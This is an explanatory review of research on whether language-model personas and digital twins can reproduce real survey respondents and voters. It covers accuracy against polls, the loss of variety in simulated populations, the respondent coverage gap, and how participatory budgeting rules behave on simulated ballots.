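| Match with real links between ethics answers (correlation) | 0.57 | 0.69 |

Fast sampling was at least as accurate on most measures. One possible reason is that the model has a persona's earlier answers in its context and can keep later ones consistent with them. It may therefore be better to present a long simulated ballot all at once.

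Neither version produced a believable electorate. On eight of the 27 questions, every persona gave the same answer in both versions. For example, all of them said that claiming government benefits without being entitled to them is never justifiable. Real Singaporeans mostly disapproved too, but their answers varied considerably and averaged 2.5 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Nearly all the personas agreed that immigrants fill important jobs, while the real public was divided. The personas came closest to the real range of opinion on homosexuality, where their answers had about two thirds of the public's spread. Lam and colleagues suggest that the model identifies it as the one moral question on which Singapore is openly split.

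This loss of variety can remove the voters a procedure is supposed to protect. If the simulated population contained no minority, any rule would pass a test of minority protection.

### Familiar questions and new ones

Verasight, an American survey company, has published a series of tests of synthetic respondents since 2025. It sells access to a panel of human respondents, so it gains if synthetic ones fail. Other polling firms have launched synthetic products, so they have the opposite interest.

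In its first test, Verasight compared 1,500 real respondents with 1,500 simulated ones. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, did better than the four other OpenAI models in the original comparison, and better than o3 and GPT-5 when those came out. Verasight's later *Synthetic Sampling Report II* added information about voter turnout and an attitude question to the profiles and let GPT-5 reason before answering. These changes did not reliably improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it, with an error of 11.3 percentage points on attitudes to immigration in one case.

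In December 2025, Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, which made it harder for the company to pick ones that suited its business. It put the questions to 2,000 American adults and had a model predict the same people's answers from their demographic traits (Verasight, *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*). Morris and Leff (2026) conclude in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* that the simulated samples failed on political and non-political questions alike, though they did better on some topics and question types than on others.

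Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes the company's attempt to build the strongest simulation it could, and reports the most favourable results. The simulated sample came within 2.1 points of the human one on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress. Two human polls of a thousand people each often differ by more than that. On newer questions, the same method was off by up to 12.8 points. Neither more agents nor larger models closed the gap, which suggests that the agents shared errors that a bigger sample cannot average away.

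### Forecasting the 2026 Senate elections

A language model cannot have memorized the result of an event that has not happened yet. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes forecasts that the company finalized five weeks before the November vote in 14 competitive races. For each state, Verasight drew 1,000 personas from a detailed population table. GPT-6-sol then estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate.

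| | Simulated voters | Polling averages, same date |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average tilt towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The margin is the gap between the two candidates, so an error of 8.3 points means that each candidate's share was off by about four points. Verasight concludes that simulation performed worse, in what it calls arguably a best case for the method. The error figures support that conclusion, but the difference was narrow. Fourteen races are a small sample, their errors tend to go in the same direction in any one year, and the two methods differed by only one in the number of winners they predicted correctly.

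Much of the simulation's disadvantage came from its tilt. The mean square error is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors around that average:

RMSE² = (average error)² + Var(error).

Subtracting the tilt leaves an error of √(8.3² − 5.7²) ≈ 6.0 points for the simulation and √(6.4² − 3.8²) ≈ 5.1 points for the polls. The simulation was therefore only slightly worse than the polls at predicting which states would be better or worse than average for each party. But nobody could have subtracted the tilt before the election, because its size was not yet known.

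The simulation also depended on human data. Verasight had adjusted its population table to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on party loyalty. These adjustments give a model much of the information it needs to predict how a state will vote, but may also anchor it to the previous election. The largest errors were among young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, for whom party and past votes are the least predictive.

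Pew's twins exaggerated the differences between groups, while Verasight's personas in the Senate test usually got the direction of a difference right but understated its size. The two studies used different questions, which may fully explain the disagreement, but the way of recording answers may also matter. Verasight asked for probabilities, so a persona with a 60% chance of voting Democratic adds 0.6 of a vote to the Democratic total. Counting every such persona as a full Democratic vote would widen the differences between groups. Anyone building a simulated electorate has to choose how to record answers, and the choice can move the result in either direction.

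### Why familiar questions come out better

One possible explanation for the pattern is that the training data contain poll results. Pollsters have asked about presidential approval thousands of times, and newspapers print the results. A model can reproduce a published figure without capturing anything about the people surveyed. If it does, its accuracy on old questions is not evidence that it will be accurate on new ones.

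Training text can also give a model knowledge that applies to new cases. From thousands of articles about elections, a model can learn that churchgoing rural Americans tend to vote Republican, which helps it predict an election that has yet to take place. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, yet it predicted individual votes in 2020 about as well as in the earlier elections. GPT-6-sol's Senate forecasts also came fairly close to the polls, although it could not have memorized the results. Memorization alone therefore can't explain the method's successes, but both tests concerned parties that the models' training text covered at length.

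A language model can simulate a population poorly even if the survey results were public before it was trained. The World Values Survey's Singapore data were public by 2022, well before OpenAI trained GPT-5.4, but the simulated population's answers had only a quarter of the real spread.

Polarization provides another explanation, which doesn't depend on the model having memorized past polls. When a question divides people by party, anyone who knows a person's party can usually guess the answer, and most of these simulations put the party in the profile or adjust for it. People with the same profile then disagree little, so little variety is lost if the model gives them similar answers. On a question that cuts across parties, people with identical profiles disagree, and the model has to reproduce a division that the prompt doesn't describe.

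If simulations match surveys because of memorization, they should fail on a brand-new question even when it splits the parties sharply. If they match because of polarization, they should succeed on that question and fail on an old one that cuts across party lines. Familiar political questions in America are often polarized too, so comparing familiar with unfamiliar questions can't show which explanation is right.

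For many procedures people want to test, both explanations suggest poor accuracy. If a town is choosing between a park, a clinic and a bus route, a model won't have read a series of old polls on the choice, and party loyalty is probably a weak predictor of who wants the bus route. A simulated electorate that comes within two points on presidential approval may still be wrong about which project residents prefer.

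## Comparisons person by person and the loss of variety

With digital twins, researchers can compare a simulation with real people one person at a time. But people contradict themselves, so researchers often ask them the same questions twice. How often people repeat their own answers shows how well a twin could reasonably do.

### Twins built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built simulated twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours about their lives and views. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview. In the latest version of the study, Claude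 Opus 5.5 predicts each person's answer to a question without seeing their actual answer to it.

| Source of the predicted answer | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Twin with both | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

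Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the retest rate, which measures how consistently people repeat their own answers. An earlier version of this study became known for a ratio of 85%, and the best twins now reach 92%. But giving every participant the most common answer would score 75%, with no variety between people. The best twins close two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency.

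In the economic games, the extra information did not help. Twins given both the interview and the survey answers predicted people's choices no better than the sample average did.

Park and colleagues also checked whether the twins, taken together, looked like the real sample.

| Property of the population | Twins with demographic facts | Twins with interview and survey answers | Real participants |
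|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers (standard deviation, real = 1) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Share of all variation along one main dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The richer profiles removed 57% to 64% of each distortion in the table, but even the best twins were too predictable from their ideology. A newer model does not always help, since twins built from demographic facts with the older GPT-4o lost little of the real spread. Several authors have since founded or taken stakes in companies that simulate people, although they designed the study and collected its data earlier.

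### Twins built from 500 answers

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, published a data set that lets other researchers build and test twins. They surveyed 2,058 Americans for about two and a half hours each, spread over four sessions. The 500 questions covered demographics, personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and classic experiments on judgement. The twins received most of a person's answers and predicted the rest, mainly the judgement experiments. A near miss earned partial credit:

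accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale.

The twins scored 71.7%, compared with 81.7% for people repeating their own answers. Random answers scored 59.2%, which means that much of the twins' score required no knowledge of the person.

Some positions that were common among participants were rare among their twins. One question described a flu that kills 10% of those who fall ill and a vaccine that prevents it but has a 5% chance of causing death. About 45% of participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did. About 45% of participants supported more deportations, while 74% of the twins opposed them. In a guessing task with one best strategy, every twin chose it, compared with about 30% of people.

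These experiments are famous, so descriptions of them may be in a model's training data. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, therefore invited the same participants to 19 further studies, many of them new, with 164 outcomes on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and misinformation. On the same kind of accuracy scale, twins with a person's full record scored 0.748, twins with only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and a model with no information about the person scored 0.734. The full record helped more in predicting who would answer higher or lower than others. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was 0.20 with the full record, 0.15 with demographic facts only and 0.08 with no information.

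Accuracy can stay the same while the correlation rises. Peng and colleagues give the example of two similar people who rate a feeling at 2 and 4 out of 7. The ratings from their demographic twins might both be 3, while those from fuller twins are 3 and 5. Every rating is one point off, but only the fuller twins' ratings are in the right order. In a vote, this improvement may matter little, because a shift that keeps everyone in the right order can still move a majority across the threshold between no and yes.

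The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The researchers describe five distortions. The twins stayed too close to the model's default answer and leaned on demographic stereotypes. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. They were also too favourable to technology and to other people, and too well informed and rational. None of the other models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, raised the average correlation above 0.23.

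### Why the twin studies disagree

Part of the problem is that people answer inconsistently. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that this noise limits how closely any twin can match them. By standard measurement theory, if people's answers on two occasions correlate at r, with independent errors, even a perfect predictor of their underlying views correlates with a single answer at only √r. For a very noisy question with r = 0.5, that limit is 0.71. Noise alone would limit a perfect twin to a correlation of 0.20 only if people's repeated answers correlated at 0.04, so most of the shortfall must come from the twins.

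A better explanation for the disagreement is how relevant a twin's profile is to the question. In the interview study, a participant's transcript contained the answer to about one in ten of the scored survey questions and gave grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten more. Personality scores and puzzle answers are probably less useful for predicting someone's view of hiring algorithms. The economic games fit this explanation, since two hours of conversation about a person's life did not improve predictions of how they would divide money. The studies also used different models, so improvements in the models may account for some of the gap. A town that wants twins to vote on a bus route should probably interview residents about how they travel, because a long general profile may add little to what their age and party already predict.

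### Real people whom no persona resembles

Even without matched individuals, researchers can ask whether each real respondent has a persona with similar views. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measure this with the respondent coverage gap. They calculate the distance between two answer profiles u and v as the average difference over M questions:

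d(u, v) = (1/M) × Σ dₘ(u, v).

On a rating scale, dₘ is the difference between the two answers divided by the length of the scale. On a question with unordered options, dₘ is 0 if the answers match and 1 if they differ. The average excludes any question that either respondent left unanswered.

Let H be a set of real respondents and G an equally large set of personas. For each real respondent, the nearest-neighbour distance to G is the distance to the most similar persona. The researchers sort these distances and take the 95th percentile, the value that only the worst-covered 5% of people exceed. Using the maximum instead would let one eccentric respondent decide the result. They then divide by the same quantity measured among the real respondents, each compared with the most similar other person:

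RCG = (95th percentile of distances from H to G) / (95th percentile of distances within H).

The denominator is necessary because few people have an exact match, even in another sample of the same public. An RCG of 1 means the personas cover the public as well as a second sample of real people would, and higher values mean they leave some people out.

Suppose 100 residents answer 20 yes-or-no questions. For 90 of them, the most similar other resident differs on two questions, a distance of 0.1. The other ten hold unusual views and mostly resemble one another. For each of them, the most similar resident differs on four questions, a distance of 0.2. The 95th of these 100 distances, in ascending order, is 0.2. Now suppose all 100 personas hold mainstream views. For each of the 90 residents, the closest persona still differs on two questions, but for each of the other ten it differs on 12, a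 distance of 0.6. The RCG is 0.6/0.2 = 3.

The RCG can fail to show that the personas leave out a very small minority. If only four residents in the same example held the unusual views, both percentiles would be 0.1 and the RCG would be 1, although the personas still missed all four. A designer concerned with such small minorities needs a higher percentile. Kumagae and Kaneko also tried the 99th percentile and the maximum, and their main result held.

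They tested six models on 100 questions each from the American part of the World Values Survey and the 2024 American National Election Studies. They sorted real respondents into groups with shared characteristics, such as women in their thirties, and compared 100 people with 100 personas in each group. They also scored three statistical baselines. The marginals baseline draws each answer separately from the group's real distribution for that question. The copula baseline also reproduces correlations between pairs of questions. The latent-class baseline divides the group into two types of respondent and draws each answer from the distribution for one type.

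The last two columns of the table reverse the comparison and give the distance from personas to the nearest real person, divided by the same denominator.

| | RCG, World Values Survey | RCG, Election Studies | Reverse ratio, World Values Survey | Reverse ratio, Election Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.27 | 1.37 | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 1.35 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
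| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.27 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 1.21 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.20 | 1.33 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.27 | 1.35 | 1.01 | 1.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Marginals | 1.16 | 1.25 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| Latent class | 1.11 | 1.14 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Copula | 1.04 | 1.09 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Every model covered the public less well than the marginals baseline, which ignores all links between a person's answers. This comparison favored the baselines, because the researchers fitted them to the same respondents they were scored on, while the models saw none of those people's answers. In a check on the larger groups, the researchers instead fitted the baselines to different members of the same group. The models still did worse than all three baselines, except that Llama 3.3 70B tied with the marginals baseline on the Election Studies. The personas therefore miss real people, but designers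 can't simply use the baselines instead, because those need real answers to the same questions, which nobody has before a new ballot.

The models' reverse ratios differ because the models misrepresent people in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 and Llama 3.3 have ratios below 1 because their personas cluster around typical profiles. On the Election Studies, the other three models have ratios above 1 because some of their personas combine answers in ways that real respondents rarely do. A procedure tested on the clustered personas would face too little disagreement, while one tested on the other models' personas would face disagreements that don't exist among real people.

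Adding personas lowers the RCG only slowly. With 10,000 personas for every 100 real people, the three models tested at that size still had an RCG between 1.09 and 1.13 on the World Values Survey, while the marginals baseline fell to 1.00. Stronger models, more reasoning and a full record of each persona's earlier answers brought some results down to the marginals baseline or slightly below it. Correcting the answer shares question by question also helped, but no setting matched the copula. The study did not include the newest frontier models.

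### Answers that follow the profile too closely

The variety that the personas lack is mostly disagreement among people with similar survey profiles. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini to simulate 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona received one respondent's characteristics and personal values and answered 15 attitude questions.

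The researchers report how much of the variation in answers a profile explains, both in units of human variance and as a share of each model's own variance. Together, these figures imply roughly the following split, where the total variance of the real answers is 1.

| | Differences between profiles | Differences among people with similar profiles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1 |
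| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

The Gemini population looks almost human in its total spread, but its variation comes mainly from differences between profiles. A profile determines a persona's answer far more strongly than it determines a real person's, which Suchecki and Florès call over-determination.

The personas also predicted individuals' answers poorly. Their answers correlated at 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the people they represented, while the estimated average answer for each profile correlated at 0.44. The models therefore overstated how much a profile affects a person's answers and were also inaccurate about which answers it predicts. Their output depended heavily on personal values, especially those closest in meaning to the question.

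The study measures how many independent directions the answers vary in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the main dimensions of the answers, the effective number of dimensions is

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

With 15 questions, the result ranges from 1, if all the variation lies along a single line, to 15, if it is equal in every direction. Real respondents scored 9.7 and the personas about 5, so a persona's views on a few issues predict its other views much better than a real respondent's do.

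Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, found the same lack of variety in free text. They recruited 3,200 people from 16 identity groups defined by race, gender, age or disability, and asked them open questions about subjects such as immigration and life in American society. Four models from 2023 answered as members of the same groups. The models' answers were less diverse than people's on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. For example, the models often described being non-binary as a uniform struggle to have one's pronouns respected, while human participants described using different pronouns and disagreeing over who counts as non-binary.

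### Possible causes of homogenization

One proposed cause is that models give the likeliest answer instead of sampling from the range of human answers. Wang and colleagues trace this to the way models learn from text, which they say rewards likely outputs and so erases differences within groups. But that training does not favour the majority answer in itself. If 70% of people in some situation write "yes" and 30% write "no", a model that gives "yes" the probability q incurs an expected penalty of

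−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q),

which is smallest at q = 0.7. A perfectly trained model would therefore keep the minority at 30%.

The minority can still disappear when the model picks an answer. The model raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1, the split stays at 70 to 30. At T = 0.5, it becomes 84 to 16, and as T approaches 0, every persona says "yes". Researchers who choose a low temperature for consistency can remove minority opinion.

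This can't be the main cause, because raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature until its text became incoherent, and its answers were still less varied in meaning than people's. Kumagae and Kaneko varied the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5, and no model's RCG changed by more than 0.033. In Suchecki and Florès's test, asking the same persona again produced only 12% of the variation found among real people with similar profiles. The models' probability distributions must already be too narrow.

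After learning from text, most chatbots are trained further to give answers that people rate as helpful or true, which could make their answers less varied. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) found an early sign of this in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, when they asked simulated crowds to estimate quantities such as the melting point of aluminium. A real crowd's guesses vary widely, though the middle guess is often good. With the most recent models they tested, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, most simulated people gave exactly the right answer. They called this "hyper-accuracy distortion" and, because earlier models did not show it, suspected that it came from the training that makes models more truthful. The effect persists in the Twin-2K-500 data, where 98.8% of twins correctly answered that the United Nations has 54 African members.

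Answers can be similarly uniform when a question has no correct answer. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, found that GPT-3.5 gave nearly the same answer every time to some questions about politics, economics and morality. Suchecki and Florès cite separate experiments in which training on human ratings made a model's output less diverse, but they caution that this doesn't establish the cause in the models they tested. Such training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the answers were also too uniform from one of the four models in the identity study, an "uncensored" version whose makers had removed moralizing answers from its training data.

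Stereotypes are another possible explanation. A text rarely states its author's race or disability, and when it mentions a group, the writer may be an outsider. A model told to speak as a member of that group may therefore repeat what outsiders think of the group. Wang and colleagues tested this by asking people to imitate groups they did not belong to. When the models answered as people with impaired vision or as non-binary people, they often sounded more like the outsiders' imitations than like the groups themselves. For example, when GPT-4 answered as someone with impaired vision, it explained its view of immigration by saying that it could not see the crowds at the border.

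Even with a long profile, a model may still rely on the stereotype. The twins that Peng and colleagues built from 500 answers differed from demographic twins by an average of 13% of the scale, and from the people they represented by 25%. In *Tastes without distinction*, a study of musical taste, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 554,940 sets of answers from three models and found caricatured links between taste and gender or race. However, Park and colleagues used interviews and a newer model, and their best twins agreed with the real person slightly more often than with the demographic prediction. Stereotyping therefore seems to weaken when the model has relevant information and can use it.

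### Minority positions and common ground

When a simulation loses variety, consensus can look easier than it is. Suppose a town draws a citizens' panel of 12 at random to decide whether to recommend the risky vaccine, and the panel can recommend it only if no member would refuse it. If 45% of residents would refuse, the chance of a panel with no objectors is 0.55¹², less than one in a thousand. If only 4% would refuse, as among the twins, the chance is 0.96¹², or 61%. Most simulated panels would then agree before any discussion, and the designer might credit the procedure with resolving a conflict that the simulation had left out.

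Simulated populations may also inflate approval counts. The simulated listeners of Ma and colleagues liked too many kinds of music. If personas were as generous towards public projects, they would approve some that real residents would reject.

Common ground between opposing parties can disappear too. Suppose a procedure ranks statements by their support in the party that likes them less. A statement with 80% support among Democrats and 45% among Republicans would score 45 and might come first. If every persona follows its party's majority, Republican support falls to zero and the statement comes last.

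Reducing opinions to fewer dimensions also affects how voting rules behave. If all voters fall along a single left-right line and each prefers options closer to their own position, at least one option wins or ties every head-to-head contest. With more dimensions, majority preferences can form a cycle, with the park beating the clinic, the clinic beating the bus route and the bus route beating the park. Voting rules often handle such cycles differently. A simulated public with too few dimensions will probably produce fewer of them, so rival rules may agree in the test but disagree in the real town.

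## Voting rules run on real and simulated ballots

Researchers can also test a simulated electorate by giving each persona the details of one real voter and the ballot that voter saw, then putting the human and simulated ballots through the same aggregation rule. Several of these studies use participatory budgeting, where the choice of rule can change which projects are funded from the same budget.

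### How the rules spend the money

Most cities use greedy selection. The rule goes through the projects from most votes to fewest, funds each one that the remaining money covers and skips the others. Suppose ten voters share a budget of 100. Six of them support both X, which costs 60, and Y, which costs 40. The other four support only Z, which also costs 40. Greedy selection spends the whole budget on X and Y, so the four who voted for Z get nothing.

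The method of equal shares gives each voter an equal part of the budget, here 10, to spend only on projects that the voter supports. A project is affordable if its supporters together hold enough to pay for it. The rule buys affordable projects one at a time, starting with the one that costs its supporters least for the satisfaction it gives them, and stops when no group can afford another. Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes*, describe two ways of counting satisfaction. In the version that has had real-world use, a project's cost measures the satisfaction it gives. If k supporters split a cost c equally, each pays c/k for c units of satisfaction, so the price per unit is

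(c/k) / c = 1/k.

The price is 1/6 for X and Y and 1/4 for Z. If the rule breaks the tie in favour of X, X's six supporters spend all their money on it and can't afford Y. The other four voters have exactly the 40 that Z costs, so equal shares funds X and Z. In the other version, every project gives the same satisfaction, so the rule buys the cheaper Y before X and ends up funding Y and Z.

Phragmén's rule is also proportional, meaning that it is designed to give each group of voters influence in proportion to its size. Voters start with nothing and receive money at the same steady rate. As soon as a project's supporters can together pay for it, they buy it if it still fits the budget, and their balances return to zero. In the example, the six can afford Y once each has received 6.67, and the four can afford Z once each has received 10. The 20 left in the budget is too little for X.

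Now suppose a simulation turns two of Z's four supporters into majority voters. Eight personas then support X and Y, and two support Z.

| Rule | Funded by the real ballots | Funded by the simulated ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection | X and Y | X and Y |
| Equal shares, before completion | X and Z | X |
| Equal shares, after completion | X and Z | X and Y |
| Phragmén's rule | Y and Z | X and Y |

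Thach, Sha and Chan (2026) point out in *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* that equal shares typically leaves money unspent, which is why the completion step is needed. One common method gradually raises every voter's share and stops before the chosen projects cost more than the real budget. In the simulation, this lets the eight majority voters buy Y as well.

The simulated result is correct for greedy selection but wrong for both proportional rules. It also hides the difference between greedy selection and completed equal shares, which now fund the same two projects. Converting only one voter would have done less harm. Z's three remaining supporters would hold 30 in total, too little to buy Z at first, but the completion step would let them buy it once each share reached 13.33. The majority could not afford Y until shares reached 14.29.

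Simulation errors can change the result of greedy selection. If the simulation had moved two voters the other way, Z would have had six supporters and greedy selection would have funded it. But personas often exaggerate the size of the majority, and greedy selection is least affected by that kind of error because it was already funding only the majority's projects.

### A student vote in Zurich

*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to repeat a human vote with language models, using GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, both now long outdated. The human ballots came from an online experiment in which 180 Zurich university students voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs. They chose among 24 projects, one for each combination of four districts, three categories and two costs. The experiment used four ballot formats: approving any number of projects, choosing exactly five,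 distributing ten points, and ranking a top five. The models cast 180 ballots in each set-up, some without a profile and some with personas built from the students' districts, interests and priorities.

For individual ballots, the researchers used Jaccard similarity, the number of projects that appear on both ballots divided by the number that appear on either. To compare the collective results, they ranked the projects by total votes and calculated Kendall's τ:

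τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

The score is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The table gives the scores when each voter chose five projects.

| | Individual similarity, no persona | Individual similarity, persona | Collective τ, no persona | Collective τ, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
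| LLaMA-2 | 0.14 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.12 |

Two ballots of five projects drawn at random from 24 have an average similarity of 0.13, so LLaMA-2 without personas was close to guessing. GPT-4's best score, 0.30, corresponds to matching slightly more than two of a student's five choices. Its collective ranking was better. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.54 means that 77% of project pairs were in the right order. Yang and colleagues did not go on to apply a proportional rule, which would have required the right combinations of projects on each ballot as well as the right vote totals.

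The order of the list also affected the models' rankings. When the researchers reversed it, the correlation between LLaMA-2's new and original rankings was τ = −0.2. GPT-4's ranking changed less, but when the projects kept their places and only their ID numbers were reversed, some of its lowest-ranked projects rose towards the top. The agents gave convincing reasons for their choices throughout, so reading individual responses would not have revealed the problem. People are also known to favour certain positions on a list, but the human experiment did not vary the order, so the study doesn't show how much worse the models were than people.

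The ballot format also affected the models more than the students. The students' rankings under different formats agreed at an average τ of 0.81, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for LLaMA-2. When they could approve any number of projects, students chose from two to all 24, while GPT-4 usually chose about five. Personas corrected some of GPT-4's own biases, such as its tendency to favour cycling projects, but made it vote for its persona's district and favourite category more consistently than the students voted for theirs. About half of the students' votes went to projects outside their own district, and about half went to projects outside their favourite category.

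A higher temperature restored some of the missing variety. Without personas, raising GPT-4's temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased the average difference between ballots (one minus their similarity) from 0.44 to 0.67, while the collective τ fell only from 0.39 to 0.37. Yang and colleagues see 1.5 as a possible compromise between variety and accuracy. At a temperature of 2, the ballots were about as varied as human ones but less accurate.

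The compromise may be acceptable for greedy selection, which uses only the totals. But equal shares depends on groups of voters who want the same things, and random variation doesn't create them. In the ten-voter case, a model could make its ballots more varied by scattering votes for Z among people who also support X. Those people might then spend their money on X, leaving Z unfunded even though it had enough votes.

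### Personas replay a Swiss town's vote

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) reached a more hopeful conclusion in a larger study, *Generative AI voting*. They created more than 50,000 personas with six language models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. They count 363 elections, but these are different combinations of vote, model, profile, ballot format and rule, all based on three US presidential elections and one participatory budgeting campaign in the Swiss town of Aarau.

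Aarau provided two sets of human ballots. In a survey before the campaign, 3,314 residents chose among five hypothetical projects. In the actual vote, which had a budget of 50,000 francs, 1,703 residents each distributed ten points over at least three of 33 projects. The researchers built personas from the survey profiles of 505 of these voters. The most useful information in the profiles was the kinds of project a voter wanted. Leaving it out reduced agreement with the human votes by 18.1%, while leaving out political interests reduced it by 3.5%.

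| Vote | Options on the ballot | Average agreement with individual voters |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential elections | 2 | 84.5% |
| Aarau survey | 5 | 28.0% |
| Aarau vote | 33 | 5.7% |

To calculate agreement, the researchers turned each ballot into a set of head-to-head comparisons. If a voter approves the playground and not the cinema nights, the ballot contains the comparison "playground over cinema nights". The researchers left out ties. The score depends on how many of the voter's comparisons also appear on the persona's ballot.

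This measure makes results on long ballots look particularly bad. Guessing scores 50% with two candidates. If the score is the share of the voter's comparisons that the persona matches, a persona that approves two of five projects at random scores 30%, and one that approves three of 33 scores 8.5%. The Aarau personas therefore seem to have contained little information about individual voters, but the fall from 84.5% to 5.7% is mostly because guessing scores lower on longer ballots.

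Agreement on the outcome, measured by comparing winners with losers in the same way, was much higher. Equal shares and Phragmén's rule averaged 69.9% agreement, which was 31.6% higher than greedy selection. When the researchers counted only the most popular equal-shares winners, matching the number chosen by greedy selection, the advantage was still 22.8%. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that fair voting rules are resilient to the errors of AI voters.

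A neural network trained on the voters' profiles and real ballots did slightly better than the language models, by 1.7% on individual choices and 2.9% on outcomes. It had an advantage because the language models did not learn from real ballots.

The personas were also inconsistent across ballot formats. Their choices in one format matched their choices in another 69% to 76% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 97% for people. Part of this gap comes from the design, because residents in the actual vote filled in only the points ballot. The researchers derived the other formats from it by counting every project with points as approved and the one with the most points as the single choice, so a resident's ballots could hardly disagree with one another. In the survey, however, people answered in all three formats. Llama 3 8B was the most consistent model, but mainly because it kept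 choosing from a small set of projects.

The study also tried a mixed electorate, in which personas replaced only the people most likely to abstain, such as those with little interest in local politics. The researchers measured how much of the agreement lost through abstention the personas restored:

recovery = (agreement with personas − agreement without) / (1 − agreement without).

Under equal shares, personas of voters with low engagement recovered up to 50% more of the loss than personas of randomly chosen voters. Recovery was about 7.5% higher under the proportional rules than under greedy selection. The check was possible because these "abstainers" had all actually voted, but real abstainers may be harder to predict.

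### Do fair rules resist simulation error?

The ten-voter case gives the opposite answer to the one from Aarau. Let H be the set of real winners, A the set of simulated winners and m the number of projects. The share of real winner-over-loser comparisons that the simulation reproduces is

agreement = |H ∩ A| × (m − |H ∪ A|) / (|H| × (m − |H|)).

The numerator is the number of projects that win both times multiplied by the number that lose both times. Greedy selection scores 100% because X and Y win in both versions. Equal shares scores 50% before completion. After completion it scores zero, even though X wins both times, because no project loses both times and so the two results share no comparison between a winner and a loser.

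Some of the advantage in Aarau comes from the measure. If the simulation picks a winners at random from m projects, its expected agreement with the real outcome is

a(m − a) / (m(m − 1)).

*Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (Maharjan, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2024) reports that equal shares funded 17 of Aarau's 33 projects, while greedy selection would have funded seven. Random sets of those sizes score 26% and 17%, so equal shares scores about nine points higher by chance. Replacing one winner with a loser also reduces agreement less for equal shares, to 88% rather than 82%. Majumdar and colleagues warn about the difference in the number of winners themselves, and their check with equal numbers corrects for most of it. The drop from 31.6% to 22.8% is about what the nine-point advantage would predict, if those figures are percentage points.

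The check doesn't remove the difference in cost. Equal shares tends to choose many cheap projects, and in Aarau it passed over the third most popular project, which greedy selection would have funded. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that cheap projects explain the stability of the result, because they need so few supporters. With n voters and a budget B, a project that costs c is affordable at the start only if its number of supporters k satisfies

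k × B/n ≥ c, or k/n ≥ c/B.

To be affordable, a project needs support from a share of voters at least as large as the share of the budget it would use. At least 21 of Aarau's 33 projects cost 5,000 francs or less, a tenth of the budget, so support from a tenth of the voters was enough for them. Every voter had to support at least three projects, so projects averaged at least 9% support. A cheap and fairly popular project had more supporters than it needed, and could stay affordable even if the simulation lost many of them.

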